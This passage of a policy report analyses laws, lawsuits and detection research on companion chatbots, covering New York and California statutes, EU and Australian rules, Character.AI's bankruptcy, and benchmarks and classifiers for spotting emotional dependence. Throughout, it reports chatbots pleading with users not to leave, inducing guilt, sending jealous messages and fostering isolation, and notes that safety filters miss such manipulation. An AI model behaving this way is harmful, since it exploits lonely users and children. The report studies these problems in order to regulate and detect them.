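Consumer and product safety law allows those 2,000 people to be counted together, because it applies to what a company supplies to all its customers. Legislators have also written rules specifically for chatbots, mostly since 2025 and largely in response to the deaths of teenagers. These rules reflect legislators' greater concern with suicide and children than with control.

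Fraser and colleagues divide chatbot rules into three groups. "Locks and blocks" restrict who may use a chatbot and what it may generate, for instance through age checks and filters for messages that encourage self-harm. Relational measures address unhealthy relationships between users and chatbots. Accountability measures require providers to assess risks, handle complaints and report to a regulator. Fraser and colleagues count notices that the user is talking to software as relational measures, but these notices are better treated separately because a provider can display them without changing the relationship.

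The classification helps identify which rules could address a pattern of individually harmless messages. An age check may keep children away from the pattern but does not protect the adults it lets in. A filter for dangerous content will pass every message. A rule about the relationship, or about how the provider looks for harm, is more likely to address the pattern.

### Notices and suicide protocols

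New York's first companion chatbot law took effect on 5 November 2025. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (Public.Law), a provider must make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) also requires the provider to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during a long one. The notice at the start is required no more than once a day.

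California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) requires providers to have a suicide protocol for all users. A provider must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would take it for a human. If the provider knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose this, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual images and suggestions. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

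SB 243 exempts bots "used only for" purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, so Fraser and colleagues think it covers ChatGPT. But New York's 2025 law exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" such purposes, so it is unclear whether that law covers ChatGPT.

Neither law covers a pattern of messages that are each harmless on their own. A companion chatbot could protest every evening when its user says goodbye and send jealous notifications whenever she visits her boyfriend, and its provider would still comply with both laws if it displayed the notices and kept a suicide protocol. The notices may help a few confused users, but most attached users already know that the companion is software.

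California nearly enacted a more relevant rule. As introduced in early 2025, SB 243 would have required providers to take reasonable steps to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals, like those of a slot machine. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, tactics for drawing users back "can amount to emotional manipulation" when those users are lonely. The final law has no rule on unpredictable rewards or on tactics for drawing users back. Legislators also narrowed the reminders, which applied to every user in LegiPlex's copy of an earlier draft.

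Twelve states had companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require disclosure and a protocol for suicidal users. Oregon's law also requires providers to use clinical best practice in deciding how a chatbot responds to someone who remains suicidal after receiving a crisis number.

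Ten of the twelve laws had extra rules for minors, which come closer to covering the four patterns of emotional leverage. Tobey and colleagues report that these rules generally require reasonable measures against emotional manipulation, dependency and manipulative engagement, such as offering points or rewards. Such a rule could apply to the currency that Linky and Paradot give users for opening the app each day. Washington's House Bill 2225 best matches the behavior in the farewell experiments, because its list of manipulative techniques includes simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete the account.

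Connecticut's law, by contrast, forbids a provider to offer a companion chatbot to minors if the provider could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. A regulator could therefore act on evidence from test accounts before any child had received harmful messages. However, with enough effort, users can get a capable language model to generate almost anything, so the law's reach depends heavily on what counts as foreseeable.

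### New York's twelve barred features

New York's second law, S9051B, goes much further. It applies to any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation, so it covers general assistants as well as companions. It exempts customer service and technical tools only if they can't discuss anything else. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

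The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that a provider may not offer to anyone under 18. Five concern how the chatbot behaves towards the child. It may not suggest that it is human, is alive or experiences human emotions. It may not imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the child or is an authority figure. It also may not present outputs as its own opinions or emotional appeals, flatter the child, or bring up the child's emotions unprompted.

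The chatbot also may not use information about the child's health, wellbeing or personal life from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago. Other restrictions cover sexual material, deception about the chatbot being a machine, and encouragement of suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug use. The law also bars outputs that encourage secrecy, self-isolation or avoiding help from suitable adults, and outputs that put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails. The attorney general may extend the restrictions to other design features that simulate companionship.

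The list does not include the word "guilt", but it would be hard for a chatbot to induce guilt without breaking the law. "Please don't leave, I need you!", one of the farewells in the Harvard audit, suggests an emotion, implies a relationship and appeals to the user's emotions. The character who grabs the user's arm is pretending to be alive. "You're leaving already?" is less clear, since a court might see it as an ordinary question.

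The teaser, the most effective line in the experiment, is less clearly covered. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" makes no obvious emotional appeal, although a lawyer could argue that wanting to say something implies feelings. The ban on putting engagement first applies only if the output also overrides a safety guardrail. Unless the attorney general extends the rules to teasers by regulation, providers may be able to keep using them with children while removing emotional pleas.

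Each barred feature counts if it appears "at any point" during an interaction, so the attorney general would not have to prove a course of conduct. Replika's "until then, you always have me" would be a problem the first time it appeared, because it implies a personal relationship. Because the law bans simulated affection, it also covers patterns built from it. It would miss a pattern built from neutral material, such as a cliffhanger at the end of every session.

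S9051B also bars much harmless or helpful conversation. A chatbot breaks the rule on emotional questions if it asks a child, unprompted, whether something upset her at school, and it may break the rule on flattery if it tells her that her essay is wonderful. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, told ABC News that several categories are broadly worded or undefined. She questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

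The memory rule could make a chatbot less safe. If a boy says on Monday that he wants to die, the chatbot is apparently barred from using that information on Wednesday to recognize a remark about giving away his guitar as alarming. The text has no exception for safety. On the other hand, the rule would make it harder for a chatbot playing a jealous character to keep up a campaign against the boy's girlfriend, because it couldn't remember her.

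The law protects only minors, but providers must use an approved method to establish that a user is an adult before offering any of the twelve features. They may not rely on the user's claim to be over 18. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, notes that providers must offer more than one method, including one that does not rely on government identification. After the check, an adult can receive all twelve features. Chen and Hiniker's participants were about 18 or older during their relationships, so the law would have protected few, if any, of them.

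### California's Adam's Law

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law is named after Adam Raine and that OpenAI supported it. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027.

The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from treating children in certain ways, several of which closely resemble behaviour that users have described. These include discouraging a child from taking breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, claiming to understand the child through a special relationship, and simulating romantic interest. They also include encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, helping to hide its use from parents, and asking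 for purchases or gifts "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship".

That last item might not have helped the woman whose quarrels with her AI boyfriend used up her free messages, even if she had been a child. The character did not have to ask her for money, because the app's message limit already gave her a reason to pay. The law bars dark patterns only in the interface for the safety features and controls it requires.

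SB 1119 also requires a child's chatbot to have persistent memory and push notifications switched off unless a parent changes the settings. Sessions are limited to one hour each and two hours a day in total. These limits affect the pattern of contact, whatever the messages contain. With notifications off, a character can't text a girl while she is out with her friends, and a child limited to two hours a day can't chat from waking until sleep, at least with one company's products. Unlike New York's law, SB 1119 lets the chatbot use information necessary for the child's safety.

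Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a provider must assess the risk of certain harms to children and take measures to reduce it. These harms include severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological harm to "a reasonable child" from using the chatbot. Because the law refers to the child's use rather than to particular outputs, an assessment could cover the combined effect of months of individually harmless messages. But a provider could argue that a character that pleads with users would not severely harm a reasonable child, however badly it affected a lonely one.

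Independent auditors must check compliance, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. Companies that make specialist companion apps are often small, so the audits may mostly cover large providers of general assistants. Legislators also dropped a broader duty for providers to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of harm to a minor. The earlier version that contained this duty also allowed punitive damages (digest in CalMatters, 2026).

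Children in California may have fewer specific protections in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026. SB 1119 deletes the special duties towards known minors in the earlier law, SB 243, including the three-hourly reminders. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the deletion would probably come before the replacement protections begin in July. SB 1119 also lets providers respond to a threat of self-harm by connecting the child directly to a crisis line instead of alerting parents, although Lecher's early coverage described the alert as mandatory.

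### Australia's code and China's draft

Industry drafted Australia's online safety code for designated internet services, and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, approves and enforces it. The code covers generative AI systems that can produce restricted material such as pornography or encouragement of self-harm, whether or not they act as companions. Providers must have qualified staff assess the risk in writing. If the risk is high, they must check users' ages and control access. If it is medium, they may reduce the risk of harmful outputs instead.

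The code also applies to sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which must require their customers to comply with it. This may help with possessive characters that run on models from elsewhere.

As written, the code is unlikely to cover a harmful pattern of messages that are each harmless on their own, because its risk assessments focus on restricted content. Fraser and colleagues point out that the regulator could issue guidance telling providers to assess relationships too. Providers must already handle complaints, report each year and employ trust and safety staff, so the regulator would have some of the information it needs.

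Fraser and colleagues think OpenAI's voluntary policies deal with relationships better than any of the laws they studied, which did not include S9051B or SB 1119. OpenAI instructs its models to respect users' real-world relationships, treats emotional reliance as a safety concern, and can move a severely distressed user to a less emotive model. But nobody outside OpenAI can enforce these policies, and OpenAI may change them.

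In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI for comment. They addressed emotional leverage more directly, and for adults as well as children. Under the draft, providers could not make it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. They had to assess users' emotions and dependence, and show a reminder after two hours of continuous use. When a user asked to leave, an emotional companion had to stop promptly and could not prolong the conversation to keep the user from leaving.

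The draft's rule on leaving would apply even to the harmless-looking teaser, and its duty to assess dependence would cover a pattern that no single message revealed. That duty would also require providers to monitor users' emotional states closely, which is a serious intrusion anywhere and a greater one where the state can demand the results.

The table compares the enforceable chatbot laws and codes discussed in most detail.

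| Rule | Whom it protects | Enforcement | Could it catch a pattern of harmless messages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 law | All users | Attorney general | No |
| California's SB 243 | All users, with extra duties towards known minors | Lawsuits by injured people | No |
| New York's S9051B | Minors, and anyone whose age is unchecked | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation | Yes, if the messages simulate feelings or friendship |
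| California's SB 1119 | Minors, or all users if the provider does not check ages | Prosecutors, up to $15,000 per child for an intentional violation, and lawsuits by harmed children | Partly, through time limits and risk assessments |
| Australia's code | Mainly children | eSafety Commissioner, up to A$49.9 million | Unlikely without new guidance |

### Manipulation and unfair practices in the European Union

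The EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025, for adults as well as children. A regulator must establish four things under the main ban:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
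4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A manipulative farewell might satisfy the second and third conditions, since the experiment's participants stayed longer than they otherwise would have. But the extra minute or so is not significant harm. A case would have to show significant harm to a user over months, such as a collapse in her health or finances. The Act allows for this, because its preamble includes harms that accumulate over time, and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 list cumulative effects among the factors to consider.

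Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can apply even if the provider did not intend the manipulation. The guidelines accept that a system may learn such techniques from its training data or from people's ratings. A companion chatbot could similarly learn from approval ratings to discourage users from leaving. Lawful persuasion that respects a person's autonomy remains outside the ban.

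A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm but not a manipulative technique, so it could apply to a constantly warm chatbot that took advantage of a child. Loneliness is not on the list, and a regulator might struggle to show that it is the kind of social situation the Act means. Fines under either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

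The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive may be more useful because it does not require significant harm. A practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and makes them take a commercial decision they would not otherwise have taken. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, even without a threat of force. If the practice targets a vulnerable group, the test is how it affects an average member of that group.

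The directive is well suited to patterns of conduct. A court must consider all the features of a practice and its context, including timing and persistence, so it could consider a month of goodbyes together. The decision at issue need not be a purchase, since the Commission's 2021 guidance also counts a decision to keep using a service. The directive's list of practices that are always unfair includes telling consumers that a trader's job or livelihood depends on their buying something. The drafters evidently had doorstep salesmen in mind, but they already recognised guilt as a sales technique.

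The directive protects consumers' economic decisions, so it fits cases where a character pleads with a user to renew a subscription, but fits much less well when a character persuades her to stop seeing her sister.

The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with deceptive and addictive design, and planned in its work programme to propose it in the last quarter of 2026. The act would impose no duties until the European Parliament and the member states agree on it, which often takes years.

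In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million after finding that it had not established a proper legal basis for using people's data, had given them inadequate information and had no effective age checks. This is Europe's best-known penalty against a companion provider, and it had little to do with emotional conduct. Data protection law can limit the information a companion has about its user, but a provider with a valid legal basis and a clear privacy notice could still run a companion that used its user's secrets to make her feel guilty.

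### Unfair and deceptive practices in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any company whose practices are unfair or deceptive. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. This could cover an app advertised without evidence as a cure for loneliness. It is less clear that a character's "I missed you" misleads a reasonable adult who knows the character is a chatbot.

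A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial, so the agency can add up the harm that a possessive character does to all its users. It can also judge the design as a whole, including messages that look harmless individually.

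The same policy statement says that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The FTC would therefore have a stronger case if it could show that users had lost money or become ill. A provider would argue that any adult can avoid the injury by deleting the app. The agency could reply with evidence that the app makes leaving harder, and the research on farewells and compulsive use would matter most here.

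Campaigners have tried to use this law in a complaint that accused Replika of love bombing. In September 2025, the FTC opened a wider inquiry and ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they measure and limit their companions' effects on children. The agency uses such orders to study an industry, and receiving one does not mean a company has broken the law.

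States can enforce similar laws of their own. Kentucky sued Character.AI's owner in January 2026. ABC News reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. A court could consider a pattern of conduct under these laws. The claim about adults matters because most of the new chatbot statutes give adults few protections beyond notices and suicide protocols.

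### Lawsuits over product defects and negligence

People harmed by a chatbot can sue its provider under general liability law. In a negligence claim, they must show that the provider owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused them damage. Product liability focuses on the product, which may be defective because of its design or because it lacked an adequate warning. Claimants do not have to prove in either case that anyone meant to control the user.

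Megan Garcia brought both kinds of claim against Character.AI's owner, and also sued its founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app's design, but not for claims about ideas its characters expressed. She did not accept the companies' free speech defence at that early stage, but she dismissed the claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

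The distinction between design and expression helps claimants who want to prove a pattern. A lawyer for a child who received thousands of affectionate messages need not show that any one of them was dangerous. She can use the messages as evidence that the provider designed a product that encouraged the child to depend on it, contacted him when he was away and lacked a way to involve his parents. A judge at that stage assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that Character.AI was defective.

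In early 2026, Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits over minors' use of chatbots, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. The settlements covered Garcia's suit and claims by families in Texas, Colorado and New York. They spared the families a trial but left other courts without a finding on whether the chatbots' design had caused the harm.

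Adam Raine's parents make similar claims against OpenAI in California, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, and also rely on the state's unfair competition law. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Some were about suicides and others about delusions and breakdowns that people said had followed long conversations with ChatGPT. Most involved adults, which extends the argument beyond children, but an adult with a previous illness and a complicated life will often find it harder to prove what the chatbot caused.

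Liability law can take account of a pattern of individually harmless messages, but only after someone has suffered serious harm. American courts are generally reluctant to award negligence damages for emotional harm alone. A user who had drifted away from her friends would have little to sue for, even with a complete record of how it happened.

In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software and medically recognised damage to psychological health, so an injured user may not need to prove a physical injury or financial loss. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove. The directive would still not cover ordinary loneliness or loss of freedom.

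### The sale of Character.AI

Even a strong claim is worth little if the company can't pay. Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises what happens to its assets and debts. KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* reported that Disney had agreed to buy some of the assets.

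*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, brand and AI models, and values its bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney won a separate package for $20 million, including a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives a lower figure for the winning bid because it counts only the cash. The sale was not yet final, because state regulators had objected and the court had scheduled a hearing for later in December.

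A bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the company and leaves injured users competing with other creditors for its remaining assets. A buyer can often acquire those assets free of most earlier claims. The chatbot statutes would still apply to the new owner, since they cover whoever provides the service. But anyone harmed under the old owner may have nobody solvent to sue except other defendants, such as Google.

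The deal also includes 21 million user accounts, according to The News International. *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* (Dent, 2026) calls the buyer a "mystery company". If the court approves the sale, a company that users know nothing about will own the characters some of them have confided in for years.

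## Detecting a pattern across conversations

Regulators and providers can act on a pattern of messages only after someone finds it, and a filter that checks each message separately against a list of forbidden content will rarely do so. Such a filter would have no reason to block "you have me", which a Replika companion said to reassure an anxious young woman. She told Chen and Hiniker that the companion then went "from being more like a tool to being more like a person" in her eyes. The remark is kind on its own, but it might be a cause for concern if the companion made it a hundred times, once each time she mentioned going out. The filter would still pass every message because it doesn't count repetitions.

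Earlier messages also affect what a chatbot writes next. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who had confided in a chatbot to different degrees, then sent the same follow-up message after each history. Across four chatbot models and 26 measures of behaviour, 119 of 832 comparisons (14%) showed a significant difference. The histories most often affected whether the chatbot accepted or challenged the user's account.

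In one of these conversations, a simulated user told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks while working on a project. Several turns later, the user mentioned looking for the project's instructions, and the chatbot advised stopping if the search triggered another attack. Someone who read only the later exchange couldn't tell whether the advice was attentive or strange. Most comparisons showed no difference, so tests on new accounts are still useful. But they miss some of what a long-standing user receives.

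### 114 donated conversations

The most detailed evidence from real chats comes from *From Reliance to Overreliance*, which Viet Cuong Nguyen and colleagues published in November 2026. They used chat histories that adult users of Replika and Character.AI had donated to an earlier study. Of the 303 people in that study, 167 agreed to share their chats, but 37 sent only screenshots. The researchers excluded the screenshots and 41 transcripts that were entirely role-play, which left 114 conversations from 110 people.

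Their taxonomy has two parts. The first lists 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, which this report calls emotional dependence. The second lists 35 relational harms, such as distress, loss of autonomy or damage to a friendship. Keeping the parts separate let the researchers check whether reliance and harm occurred together instead of assuming it. They counted a harm only if the conversation linked it to the chatbot, so a user's mention of sadness about a bereavement did not count on its own.

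Three to five of the researchers independently labelled each conversation, turn by turn, and kept the labels that a majority accepted. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The median alpha was 0.76 across the 36 labels for which they could calculate it, and 34 of these reached at least 0.60. The other 13 labels, all harms, never appeared in the final data. The paper also reports a median raw agreement of 76.5%, which is too low to produce such high alphas from the same yes-or-no decisions, so the two figures probably cover different sets of turns.

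At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), but in only 1,243 of the 12,726 user turns (9.8%). Relational harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%). The researchers then tested whether language models could find the behaviours. The table gives the best F1 score for each. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases the model finds, and a perfect score is 1.

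| User behaviour | Times found | Conversations | Best F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares private life | 608 | 35 | 0.85 |
| Treats the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 0.70 |
| Trusts its personal advice | 201 | 22 | 0.91 |
| Depends on it for comfort | 178 | 16 | 0.78 |
| Defers to it on emotional matters | 87 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Is upset when it drops its role | 42 | 8 | 0.77 |
| Takes on emotions from it | 32 | 9 | 0.91 |
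| Fears losing it | 27 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Makes it part of their identity | 26 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Is hurt after a conflict with it | 24 | 6 | 0.78 |
| Calls it uniquely understanding or supportive | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Feels less alone because of it | 7 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Feels less need for other people | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Cannot stop returning to it | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows account for 62% of what the researchers found, and both include much ordinary use. Telling a companion that your parents have been fighting counts as sharing your private life, and one user was counted in the second row for asking a character about its "life as a spy". The 63.2% therefore doesn't measure how many users are emotionally dependent, and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim it does. The link with harm is also partly due to definition, because the listed harms include "dependency" and "attachment", which overlap with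 several of the behaviours.

The researchers ran three openly available models on their own computers, so that no outside company received the chats. They gave a model one user turn at a time for each behaviour, with up to five turns before and after it. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one combination of model and instructions met their standard. They tried many combinations on the same conversations and reported the best, so the scores would probably be lower on new data.

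The two behaviours that no model could detect, feeling less need for other people and being unable to stop returning, are among the closest to isolation and emotional dependence. They were also the rarest, with six examples in total, so the result may reflect the small number of examples more than the models' ability.

The study also provides little evidence about pressure that builds over weeks. Only 63 participants' files had usable dates. Their histories covered 92 days on average, but the median was a tenth of a day (about 2.4 hours). Half of these participants had no more than two sessions.

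### Why one flag proves little

Suppose each user turn has a 9.8% chance of a flag, regardless of the other turns. The chance of at least one flag in n turns is 1 − 0.902^n, which is 64% for 10 turns and 99% for 50. A talkative user can send 50 messages in an evening. If one flag were enough to establish a harmful pattern, nearly every regular user would have such a pattern.

Real flags are not independent, however. Five of the 114 conversations contained 60.7% of flagged turns, and one had 294. The 42 conversations without flags contained nearly 3,600 user turns. If flags were independent, about 350 of those turns would have been flagged. The formula therefore overestimates how many conversations contain a flag. But this clustering also makes the number of flags in a conversation informative, since a conversation with 294 is very different from the typical flagged one, which had four.

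The number of flags should be measured against how much a user writes, because people who write more will collect more flags. It also matters which behaviours occur together. Nguyen and colleagues think that treating the chatbot as a companion indicates little by itself, but may indicate more if the user also defers to it, calls it irreplaceable or becomes distressed.

A trend can be informative even when individual messages hardly change. Suppose a woman sends her companion chatbot 300 messages a month. In January, 10 of them ask whether she was right in some disagreement. In April, 60 do, and she has stopped mentioning what her friends think. Any of the April messages could have been sent in January, so a reviewer would notice the change only by comparing the months.

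### What the chatbot did

All 14 behaviours describe the user, but a legal test must also examine the system's conduct. In one of the donated conversations, a chatbot encouraged a young woman to see a therapist. She replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. The researchers recorded a relational harm, although the chatbot's advice was sensible. A regulator who read only her side would see that she became distressed while talking to a companion chatbot, and might wrongly blame the provider.

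Another user told her companion that she felt "really guilty" for not making enough time for it. The chatbot had just expressed support and admiration, and had not pleaded with her. A third user was playing out a break-up with a character who kept seeking attention and reassurance. The character's behavior is closer to the conduct a legal test would cover, although the break-up was fictional.

To measure conduct fairly, an auditor should calculate the share of opportunities in which the chatbot applied pressure. If a companion disparages friends in 30 messages, it matters whether the user mentioned friends 40 times or 4,000. The farewell audit measured this share for goodbyes, and the same method could be used when a user mentions a friend, disagrees with the character or returns after an absence.

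### Benchmarks for companions

In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, from 53 detailed Reddit posts about AI companionship. They identified behaviours such as declaring love for a chatbot or preferring it to people, and used language models to write 368 messages showing 31 of these behaviours. They then used another model to check each tested model's replies to these messages for traits that encourage companionship, such as flattery and attempts to prolong the chat, and traits that limit it, such as suggesting human support.

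In mid-2025, all four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested encouraged companionship more than they limited it. Reinforcing isolation was the rarest of the traits that encourage companionship. Kwok and colleagues have since used the same criteria on eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All eight agreed with users more, and did more to keep them talking, than human supporters did in a collection of emotional support conversations. The results for isolation were mixed, and some models scored below the human supporters.

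INTIMA is inexpensive to run and good for spotting a chatbot that readily says it loves the user. But it tests only one reply to one message, so it can't distinguish a companion that does this once from one that does it every night. *CompanionBench* (2026) uses longer exchanges and is designed to separate useful support from warmth. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom despite being the most immersive, which suggests that a single score for warmth could reward the wrong products.

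Even human ratings need careful interpretation. In *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) generated 2,240 conversations showing 16 chatbot behaviours and asked people to rate them. Behaviours associated with companionship, such as validation, made the chatbots seem less likeable and less trustworthy. But people rating someone else's conversation may dislike a reply that an attached user would love, so their ratings are a poor guide to its effect on that user.

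### Simulated users and product versions

Longer tests usually need simulated users, because deliberately exposing people to months of manipulation would be unethical. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,300 scenarios in which one language model played a user and another played the companion. The simulated user tried to provoke a particular harmful behaviour, such as control or manipulation, and a third model judged whether the companion had shown it. The researchers ran separate conversations of one, three, five and seven turns.

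| Companion model | Harmful behaviour in one-turn chats | Harmful behaviour in seven-turn chats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9.0% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Average of all ten models tested | 9.8% | 28.1% |

In 84% of the seven-turn conversations that went wrong, the first failure came after the first reply, so a one-turn test would have missed it. The higher failure rate in seven-turn conversations does not show that companions become worse as a conversation goes on, because a model has seven chances to fail. If every turn carried an independent risk of 9.8%, about 51% of these conversations would have gone wrong, well above the 28.1% that did.

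The newer models from OpenAI and Google did far better than the older ones, but a good overall score can hide a particular weakness. GPT-5.6 Luna had the best overall score but failed 27% of the tests in which the companion might be unfaithful to its user. The comparison also doesn't show how an update would change a companion app, because the models in each pair belong to different product lines and an app adds its own persona, memory and tuning. To find that out, a tester should run the same characters and scripts on the app just before and just after the update.

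In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models in 30-day relationships with simulated users, who ranged from early childhood to age 29 and had one of three levels of psychological vulnerability. Their estimate of risk stabilized only after about 20 days, or 140 turns, and they conclude that short tests make companions look safer than they are.

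Their main measure is weak evidence for this. They counted the simulations whose average safety score stayed at or above the first day's score. By day 30, this was true of 37.5% to 55.6% of simulations, depending on the model. If the scores had only fluctuated around a steady level, roughly half of the averages would still have ended below the first day's score. A simulation that started with a perfect score could only stay level or fall.

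Shen and colleagues also found that emotional dependence was one of the areas where the models did worst. These problems tended to show up early, so a short test may catch some of the replies that encourage dependence. Two models did worse with moderately vulnerable users than with highly vulnerable ones, perhaps because open distress triggers safeguards that milder signs do not. A test that includes only users in obvious crisis could miss this weakness.

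All these results depend on how realistic the simulated users are. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0 on an index where humans scored 92.7. In another study, switching simulators changed the same assistant's score by 17.2 percentage points. Neither study concerned companionship, where a convincing simulated user would also need to become attached, sulk and change their mind. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) adds that most simulators cover only a few sessions.

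Text-based simulations also leave out parts of the app beyond the chat, such as notifications, rewards and offers to upgrade. Hands-on audits like the one by Rauh and colleagues can record these, but a few testers can follow only a few accounts.

### What providers test

Providers are much better placed to run these tests because they have the chat logs and can compare versions directly. Fraser and colleagues rate OpenAI's rules on unhealthy relationships highly. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 had met the company's standard in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version.

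That is a large improvement, but OpenAI wrote the test's standard, chose the conversations and graded the replies automatically, so the 97% doesn't measure how often attached users receive a good reply in ordinary use. Other providers may know less about their products. McGlynn and colleagues found that some companies do not search for breaches of their own policies.

### Role-play and false alarms

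Automated classifiers often mistake fiction for abuse. In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) asked 20 language models to classify 2,123 Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. In one harmless role-play, a group quarrelled over its escaped "sacrifice" while Replika's character slipped away. Some models classified this as physical aggression.

Individual models wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of harmless conversations. The model with the lowest rate still put only 53% of all the conversations in the right category. Manipulation was the hardest category. Even the most precise model was right only 75% of the time when it labelled a conversation manipulative. These figures may slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because the human annotator saw their answers before settling on the final labels.

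Specialised filters also detect manipulation poorly. In tests by Liao and colleagues, two standard safety filters, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, detected no control or manipulation, even when given definitions of both. A filter that the researchers trained on failed companion conversations reached an F1 score of 0.78 for control but only 0.46 for manipulation.

False alarms become a bigger problem when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a detector finds 95% of the turns in which users call the chatbot uniquely understanding or supportive, and wrongly flags 1% of other turns. If one turn in five contained the behaviour, as in the detection tests by Nguyen and colleagues, about 96% of the detector's flags would be correct. But only 16 of the 12,726 turns in the donated conversations contained it. The detector would find about 15 of those and raise about 127 false alarms, so nearly nine in ten flags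 would be wrong.

Excluding role-play reduces false alarms, but it can also remove evidence. Many companions exist only as characters, and the chatbot that threatened suicide was playing one. Role-play is also hard to separate from other conversation. The researchers excluded transcripts that were purely role-play, yet one of the 12 conversations with relational harm centred on a fictional break-up. A reviewer could instead look for the moment when a user steps out of the story, for example to say that she is frightened or wants the character to stop, and check whether the chatbot's behaviour continues.

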